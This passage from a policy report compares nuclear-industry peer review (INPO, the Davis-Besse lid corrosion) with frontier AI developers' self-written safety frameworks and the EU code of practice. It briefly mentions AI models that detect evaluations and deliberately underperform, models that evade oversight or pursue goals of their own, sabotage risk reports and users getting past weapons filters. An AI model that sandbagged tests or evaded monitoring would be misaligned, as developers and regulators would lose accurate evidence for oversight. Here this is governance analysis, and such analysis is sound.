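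Some recent results are less encouraging. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows. INPO also wants to halve, from 2021 levels, the number of consequential events caused by equipment, operations, maintenance and engineering, but concedes that this is proving difficult.

INPO's contribution to the long improvement is hard to isolate because all the American operators joined, leaving no plants without peer review for comparison, and the regulator changed at about the same time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* recounts that the NRC was already grading reactors before 1979, gave Three Mile Island B's, and overhauled the system after the accident. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, credits utilities, the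 NRC and INPO together, along with the NRC's shift towards focusing on the largest risks. Owners also had a commercial motive to improve, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut.

Individual problems provide somewhat better evidence. Failures of main generators that interrupted production or prolonged an outage doubled between 1999 and 2003, and emergency shutdowns caused by generator problems rose from about two a year to about five. INPO and the utilities began sending specialist teams to plants in 2004 and stopped once performance had improved, but INPO had to resume monitoring generators in 2016. The teams may not have caused the improvement, because INPO intervenes when a figure is unusually bad, and such figures often improve by themselves.

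Peach Bottom is stronger evidence, because INPO's complaints helped bring about the shutdown and its panel then rejected the restart plan. Overall, peer review probably helped find problems and spread remedies, while the regulator gave companies a reason to act on them. The evidence does not show more precisely how much each contributed.

### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), Congress's audit office (GAO) called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

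The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal nozzles pass through the lid, and if one cracks, the escaping water turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. Under some conditions the acid eats through carbon steel quickly. At Davis-Besse it had removed the full thickness of the steel, more than six inches, over an area of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to hold back the pressurised water, was still doing so. Workers found the hole because a nozzle they were repairing tipped over.

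Warnings had been accumulating for a decade. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* starts its account of cracked nozzles with a French plant in 1991. Two years later, American owners of similar reactors concluded that staff on routine inspections would notice a leak well before it did serious damage, and the NRC agreed. It encouraged plants to install more sensitive leak detection, but they did not. Tests later indicated that leaking acid could remove about four inches of steel a year, even when the leak was too small for the existing systems to measure directly. Some people at the NRC knew of these results, but most of its staff did not recognise their importance.

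In 2001, inspectors found more dangerous cracks at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, and by the end of November they had found cracked nozzles in every other reactor from the same manufacturer except Davis-Besse. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant stopped for refuelling in the spring. The NRC started preparing an order to shut the plant, then let it run until 16 February 2002.

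Staff at the plant had seen signs of the damage. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, mentions filters clogged with boric acid and fine particles of corroded metal, deposits on the air coolers, and large deposits on the lid. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an NRC inspection team found evidence of corrosion dating back to at least 1998. But other leaks left deposits on reactors of this make too, and both the industry and the NRC expected dry boric acid crystals to do little harm.

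If INPO was already visiting plants every two years, its teams went to Davis-Besse about twice while the evidence was there. INPO does not publish its evaluations, so the public cannot look up the grades. The NRC's task force concluded that the NRC, the plant and the wider industry had all failed to follow up on experience from other plants. Ensuring that follow-up was one of INPO's main purposes. Although the necessary information existed, too few people connected it, and peer reviewers may be poorly placed to do so when their own plants rely on the same inspection rounds and the same belief that leaks will show up in time.

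The discovery led to several revisions. The task force made 51 recommendations, and the NRC's senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In 2003, after leaks of borated water had corroded reactor parts in several cases, INPO began sending specialists to look for such damage. It published principles for a strong safety culture in 2004 and replaced them in 2012 with a version developed with the NRC and the World Association of Nuclear Operators. In 2016, it extended the specialist visits to buried pipes and tanks. FirstEnergy also had to change how it ran the plant, and it took until 2009 to satisfy the NRC that it had done so. The rules did change, but only after a near-disaster that the regular reviews had not prevented.

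### Candour and secrecy

INPO argues that its reviews would stop working if outsiders could read them. Staff speak frankly to a visiting team because they expect it to keep what they say private and use it constructively. Members must therefore keep the reports inside their companies and try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. But if INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the plant's managers to report this to the NRC, and makes sure the NRC finds out if they do not.

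The argument is plausible, since managers will be careful about admitting mistakes if they expect to be quoted in court. But an industry with a shared reputation also has a reason to conceal its failures. After the 1979 accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly out of court.

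People who live near a plant cannot find out its grade, although the head of every other nuclear utility knows it. Independent researchers cannot readily test whether plants with poor grades go on to have more accidents, which would be the most direct check on whether the grades are meaningful. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. The confidential reports might resolve this dispute, but neither side can use them in public.

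The NRC's own inspections reduce this problem, because the NRC publishes most of its findings on reactor safety. INPO could also publish more without discouraging candour. Concern for candour justifies withholding interviews and reports on named plants, but INPO could publish the number of plants that received each grade every year without identifying any of them.

### What to check among AI developers

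The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill thought the oil industry could adopt INPO's principles but would have to modify its model. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs, while oil companies move between sites and use more varied technology, which they may not want competitors to see. Oil executives would also need assurance that cooperating on safety would not break competition law. The commission insisted that the new safety body be separate from the industry's lobbying organisation. These concerns apply to AI developers too.

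| What the nuclear industry had | What to check among AI developers |
|---|---|
| An accident at one plant threatened every operator's business. | Would one developer's accident cost the others customers or their freedom to operate? |
| Every licensed operator belonged to INPO, and leaving put its insurance at risk. | Does every frontier developer take part, and what does it lose by leaving? |
| People who ran other plants spent two weeks on site. | Do equally expert outsiders get to examine unreleased models, internal test results and safeguards, and for how long? |
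| Chief executives heard every plant's grade and had to explain the worst ones. | Do the heads of AI companies see one another's results and answer for their own? |
| A better grade lowered the insurance premium. | Does a result change what a developer pays or what it may release? |
| Members reported urgent failures within days, and INPO could turn the lessons into duties for all. | Is there a deadline for sharing incidents, and has one company's incident changed the requirement for the others? |
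| The regulator ran its own inspections and could shut a plant. | Can a public authority test models itself and stop a release? |
| INPO did not lobby for nuclear power. | Does the organisation that runs the reviews also lobby for the industry? |

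## Safety frameworks that AI companies write and revise themselves

The companies that build frontier models began by writing rules for themselves. In a safety framework, a developer sets out its capability thresholds, the evaluations it runs, the safeguards it applies and who decides whether a model goes ahead. The developer also decides when to revise the framework. American nuclear operators, by contrast, answer to inspectors from other utilities and to a federal regulator that can shut them down.

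Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul. They promised to publish similar frameworks before the next summit, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray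 and colleagues, 2025).

### How a framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Once a model might be that capable, Anthropic applies a set of safeguards called ASL-3. These include filters on users' requests and the model's answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security measures to stop thieves from copying the model.

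Anthropic's experts test its models, gather other evidence and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly available models and the riskiest models used internally. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. For each threat in the report, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

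The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. Normally they only inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. But the board and the trust must approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

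Revisions follow a similar process, in which the chief executive and the officer propose a change and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic then publishes the new text with a changelog. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The policy gives no outsider the power to block a release or a revision. Anthropic is therefore both the centre and the only unit in the experimentalist model.

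### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic kept the first version of its framework for almost thirteen months, but revised the framework four times in the four and a half months after version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. The table uses "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power.

| Version | Thresholds | Required tests | Interval | Commitment to pause | Outside review | Anthropic's reason |
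|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels for models, each with matching safeguards | Tests specified in advance, with a fixed elicitation budget and a sixfold safety buffer | Tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, or every three months | Pause if safeguards for the next level are not ready | No general duty to seek outside advice on assessments | First version |
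| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for speeding up AI research; self-replication now only prompts more testing | A reasoned case that the model is far enough from each threshold | Fourfold rise, or six months of improvements after training | Kept | Outside experts advise on assessments | The best tests change too often to fix in advance, and three-monthly testing crowded out better testing |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | No more promise to define the next level's tests early | No change | Kept | No change | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and insiders add little to the relevant threats |
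| 3.0, February 2026 | Company plans separated from recommendations for the whole industry | An overall argument about risk, with supporting evidence | Risk Reports every three to six months | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Required if a heavily redacted report covers highly capable models | If one company paused alone, the least careful would set the pace |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | AI research threshold redefined twice; novel weapons threshold revised | Clearer rules for analysing single models between reports | Reports may describe the position up to 30 days earlier | Anthropic clarifies that it may always choose to pause | The trust can demand a review and must approve the reviewers | Some wording was unclear, and the AI research threshold proved hard to define |

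Since version 3.0, the fixed interval has applied to reports rather than tests. The reports must also include the company's reasoning about overall risk, which the old testing rules did not cover.

### Corrected tests and relaxed duties

A correction can be told from a relaxation by comparing what the old and new texts would require for the same model. The revision corrected a test if the company would owe the same safeguards under both texts and only the way of measuring the model has changed. It relaxed a duty if the old text would have required the company to add safeguards or stop, and the new one would not.

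Anthropic's removal of the sixfold buffer is a good example of a correction. Version 1.0 of its policy called for tests that would give warning while a model was still well short of a threshold, with a margin of six times the model's effective compute. Anthropic later concluded that nobody could estimate such a margin with confidence. The number implied more rigour than the science could support, so dropping it lost little. The company also no longer sets a fixed share of computing power for its testers to spend on elicitation, and instead requires them to match the effort it expects from a real adversary. This requirement is harder for outsiders to check, but it better fits the purpose of the test.

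On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0 of its policy by October 2024. It finished a round of tests three days late. It replaced some placeholder tasks in a test of autonomy without amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage may have required an amendment. Some tests left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step, and those in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the added risk to be minimal in every case.

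The company responded to the elicitation gaps by tracking them more carefully. It responded to the late tests by doubling the testing interval to six months, arguing that the three-month deadline had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. This is a fair argument, given how much elicitation affects results. But a three-day delay is weak evidence that the interval should be three months longer, and a company that finds it has broken its own rule and then changes the rule to allow what it did needs a better reason than an outside rule-maker would need for the same change.

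Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the range of people whom ASL-3 security has to keep from stealing a model. The only insiders excluded by the earlier text were highly sophisticated ones working for a hostile state, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time. The company argued that the weapons threat at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. That may well be right, but Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion in 2024, when meeting the standard was not yet urgent.

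The largest relaxation came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. It replaced the promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic had stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own.

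Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made its promise to stop much narrower. The company's stated reason, which was unrelated to Opus 4.6, was that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic accepted that this had not happened yet. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although it didn't think the policy required one, which is evidence against the idea that it was simply avoiding paperwork. Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to disclose more than before, with new duties that include regular Risk Reports and a public "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals for its safeguards.

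### A threshold that Anthropic redefined and then met

The higher AI research threshold soon put the new policy to use. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. "Dramatically" here means double the rate. AI capabilities grow by multiplication, so if they normally grow by a factor of g in a year, doubling the rate means growing by g², or two years' worth in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, giving g = 9, and the doubled rate is 81. For any observed growth G, the acceleration is

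a = ln G / ln g,

and the threshold is at a = 2.

For this doubling to count, Anthropic requires progress to be twice as fast as both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI helped much. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

The revision of 8 July 2026 settled whether AI tools would meet the threshold if they only kept research from slowing down. Suppose research would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal. Progress is then twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might continue without speeding up, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. The reasoning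 is coherent, but the change narrowed the threshold when the company was getting close to it.

Anthropic's next Risk Report assessed its models as of 15 July, one week later. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report, while the public version gave it as "less than a factor of 2". With the policy's example baseline, 1.97 would mean growth of about 76 times in a year, short of the 81 times required. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. But on 6 November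 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's published findings that they had (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document on Claude Mythos 5.2 dated 9 November, it had stated that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend. The July revision, whatever its motive, did not prevent Anthropic from declaring the threshold met four months later. Outsiders cannot fully check the declaration because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence, including its forecasts for future models.

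Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required specific safeguards for dramatic acceleration, and the company promised not to proceed without them. For the same threshold, version 3.4 calls for a list of company plans instead. Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats from insiders and from its own models. It also plans ambitious security research, deeper tests of its models' behaviour, and outside review of its Risk Reports. It completed one item ahead of the target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by 6 October the company had built an automated system to find weaknesses in its biological weapons filters, and had compared it with the outsiders who had tried to break the filters for rewards.

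On 30 November, Anthropic also delayed the public release of its latest model by six weeks and limited its employees' use of it because the safeguards against misuse were not yet good enough, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It might wait longer if it was still dissatisfied in January. The company showed real restraint under the more flexible policy, but it chose both the standard and the length of the delay, and it can change either. The delay may also have cost less than such decisions are supposed to. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), although one day's trading is poor evidence of the long-term cost.

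### When a competitor is less careful

Anthropic's policy now makes its strictest promises depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match their safeguards and delay as long as that takes. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but may carry on in the meantime.

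None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are closely matched and at least one has weak safeguards. A competitive market could plausibly look like this, and this is when a commitment to stop would be most valuable. The companies also know little about one another's unreleased models, and Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

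OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception, quoted in Fortune (2025), that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the critics of the new framework.

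OpenAI may use the exception only if overall risk does not rise, as The Decoder noted. It also committed to first confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment, and keeping its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. When the facts are unclear, OpenAI's duty should therefore remain in force, while Anthropic's conditional promises may never take effect. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met. If two companies each had such an exception and each judged the other's safeguards inadequate, both could lower their standards while following their own rules. Before 2026, Anthropic's policy also allowed it to lower safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones.

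OpenAI revises its framework less often. Version 2 came sixteen months after the first and dropped persuasion as a tracked category, because OpenAI judged that the risks from persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. The first version's top level for persuasion had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, which is hard to see as a minor harm. The category partly returned in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that covers "harmful manipulation" to meet Californian and European legal requirements.

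In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Besides the breach, OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached Critical. OpenAI therefore began its rewrite just as the framework's heaviest requirements were about to apply for the first time, much as Anthropic had in May 2025. Like Anthropic then, OpenAI was also adding protections, including new monitoring that used about 20% extra computing power. The rewrite should be judged by comparing what the old and new texts would require for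 a model like Astra.

It also matters who applies the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", which work much like the other companies' thresholds. The company revised it in February and September 2025. In the February version, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic took a similar position a year later. In the September version, the company extended safety reviews to some large internal uses of models and added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. So by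 2026, all three companies had made some of their duties depend on what their competitors did.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and grouped them into risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They published all 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, with quotations and reasons.

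Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%. This hypothetical score is the most useful result for judging whether companies learn from one another, because it counts only practices that at least one of them has already promised.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practice combined | Gap in percentage points |
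|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without waiting for a scientific breakthrough, for example by appointing a senior risk officer or bringing in internal auditors. Yet only Anthropic described such an officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In analysis, even a combination of the best parts of every framework scores low, which fits the view that part of the difficulty there is scientific. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories.

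Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or vaguer in revision without a clear justification. If a company does not record what it changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision improved or weakened the framework. Anthropic does better here than the scores alone suggest, because it logs its changes and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. That record allows outsiders to question the timing of its revisions.

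The scores measure what companies promise on paper, which may differ from how careful they are in practice. The grading involves judgement, and the criteria came from earlier work by one of the graders, all of whom did the study at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for this kind of risk management. The scores also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which would probably gain points for its Risk Reports and lose points for its weaker promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also compares companies, but it covers much more than their frameworks.

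### Can a company bind itself?

The companies' best argument for flexibility is their own experience. Anthropic wrote precise rules in 2023 and found within a year that several of them measured the wrong thing or could not be carried out. A law containing the same rules would probably have taken longer to fix. This is a strong case for letting developers change their tests, but it has little bearing on whether they should be able to change the consequences of a bad result.

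Companies point to their competitors to justify going ahead despite a promise to pause. If one developer's pause only lets a more reckless one take the lead, keeping the promise could increase the danger. The argument depends on how far ahead the others are, whether they would pause too, and how much a responsible company does with its lead. Outsiders can check little of this, and the argument can justify going ahead at almost any level of risk. Anthropic has accepted some limits on its use of the argument. It must acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, and it must get approval from its board and trustees when it relies heavily on the comparison with competitors.

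In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives a more hopeful account of competition. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits choose a company for its responsible practices and other companies then copy those practices. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is some evidence for this, though pressure from governments also helped. The scores are evidence against it, because by 2025 most companies had not copied even those of their peers' governance practices that required few resources, though a single round of scores cannot show whether they were catching up.

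Publishing a promise puts some pressure on a company to keep it, because staff and critics can quote it and breaking it looks worse than never having made it. Stelling and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the current frameworks are more useful for helping companies learn than for helping outsiders hold them to account. Phrases such as "may consider" are too vague for anyone to predict what a developer will do. California's law allows fines for breaking a published framework and requires large developers to justify important changes, but developers still choose most of what they promise.

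A company could limit its own power to revise its framework and still be able to update its tests. Anthropic has taken a small step towards this with its Roadmap, which commits it to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it cannot reach it. It has no equivalent rule for the thresholds and safeguards in its main policy. Such a rule could require a waiting period before any relaxation takes effect, or bar relaxations once a model is near the relevant threshold. Either version would have applied to version 2.2 of the policy while still allowing Anthropic to correct the sixfold buffer. However, the board could repeal this rule too.

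Amodei now wants legislation. He still regards a general halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but argues that the industry must slow down. CyberScoop reports that, of two ways to do this, he prefers blocking the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist, with a federal body deciding when a pause is warranted. This would hold every developer to something close to the promise that Anthropic gave up in February.

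## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for all providers of general-purpose AI models, including frontier models. A provider is roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Providers don't need official approval before releasing a model, but they have heavier duties if it carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

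Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and does so through its AI Office.

### From the Act down to a single model

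Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough, so the Act provides for a code of practice to supply the details. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) appeared on 10 July 2025. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting and took comments from providers, civil society and other specialists over nine months. Of the code's three chapters, those on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security is for models with systemic risk.

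A company that signs the safety chapter has to write a safety framework and a Model Report, which explains why the company considers a particular model safe enough to release.

European standards bodies are supposed to add technical standards later. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The code offers less protection, since following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Act's institutions, found that many of the standards needed to put the Act into practice were still missing. The move to standards may also change who drafts the rules. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) points out that large multinationals dominate standards committees because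 few others can afford to keep experts on them.

| Layer | Who writes it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The Union's legislators, though the Commission can adjust some parts, including the criteria for systemic risk | When the legislators or the Commission act |
| Code of practice | Independent experts working for the Commission | The AI Office reviews it at least every two years |
| Safety framework | The provider | The provider assesses it at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to |
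| Model Report | The provider | Normally every six months for the provider's most capable models, and sooner if there is reason to |
| Technical standards | European standards bodies | Still to come |

Providers therefore write the layers that change most often. Two years is a long time between revisions when a hard benchmark can saturate within a year. However, the code does not name any benchmark, so its text can outlast the tests that companies use to comply with it.

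### What a signature brings

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's duties bind them either way. According to the European Commission's Q&A on signing, companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission will focus on checking that they follow it. The Commission also promised not to treat signatories as having broken the code if they needed time to put every measure in place.

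A company that doesn't sign the code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the company's measures with those in the code, so even a company that rejects the code may have to work through it. Such a company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works.

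This is a mild penalty default. In the inequality C < p × D, p is high because a company that refuses to sign can expect extra scrutiny, but D is only additional paperwork and questions. C is also low for a company that would have to do most of the same work under Article 55 anyway. That may explain why most of the leading Western developers signed. In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

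### Setting tiers and testing the model

The safety chapter has ten commitments, most of them divided into numbered measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text along with a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting.

Measure 2.1 requires a provider to look for any systemic risk that its model might pose. The provider must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Measure 2.2 requires it to develop scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. Signatories must assess manipulation even if their own frameworks leave it out. OpenAI, a signatory, had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the code appeared.

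For each of these four risks, Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define tiers, which work like capability thresholds. The provider chooses where to set the tiers, but they must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A provider whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to define a higher one. Measure 1.1 also requires the provider to estimate when its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and providers may pool their forecasts.

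Measure 3.2 requires the evaluations to be at least "state-of-the-art" and to include open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted. Under the chapter's glossary, a rigorous evaluation should produce results that are accurate within the test setting, predict how the model behaves outside it, and can be reproduced by other researchers. The glossary's suggestions include keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating tests under different conditions, reading the transcripts, and measuring how well the model can evade oversight. Its definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms.

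None of this sets a pass mark for companies, but the code defines "state of the art" more precisely than the Act does. The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice that goes beyond best practice. If several companies adopt a better way of eliciting a model's abilities, the others have to catch up even if the text stays the same. An introductory clause in the chapter adds that a new method deserves wider adoption if it works at least as well as existing ones and is more efficient.

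The requirement will rise with practice only if the AI Office compares the companies' evaluation methods and tells the companies what it found. The companies send the full details of their evaluations to the AI Office and do not have to share them with one another. A company can learn from what its competitors publish, but only the AI Office can see how all the signatories test their models.

The code normally requires independent outside evaluators to take part in evaluations before a model's release. An encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exemptions in Appendix 3.5. A provider does not need outside evaluators if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find anyone suitably qualified. It must justify either exemption in its Model Report. The first saves companies from paying for a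 full outside review of every small update. The second is harder to defend, because it is most likely to apply when a risk is so new that few people know how to test for it. The glossary defines independence strictly, excluding evaluators who depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management.

### The decision to release

Before deciding, the provider has to allow for a safety margin. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to take account of weak elicitation, improvements in the model after testing, and the chance that somebody will get around the safeguards. The margin is not a fixed number, unlike the sixfold buffer that Anthropic dropped in 2024.

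Measure 4.2 allows the provider to go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the analysis. This requirement is close to the promise that Anthropic narrowed in February 2026, and a signatory can't remove it by publishing a new version of its own framework. But the company still decides what counts as acceptable, so it could relax its criteria and comply with the wording of Measure 4.2 if it can justify the change under Measure 4.1.

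The provider explains its decision in the Model Report. Measure 7.2 calls for a detailed justification and the foreseeable conditions in which it would no longer hold. Measure 7.3 requires all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks, an account of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can use these samples to check whether the provider has interpreted a score correctly, and it can ask for more.

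Measure 7.7 requires companies to give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. They can redact it only if a national security law requires them to. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days later, if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. Europeans could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the evaluation results.

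### What makes a report or framework out of date

Testing continues after release. The provider runs lighter evaluations at trigger points it has defined in advance, such as a certain amount of training or a wider group of users (Measure 1.2). It must also normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5). It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can usually delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

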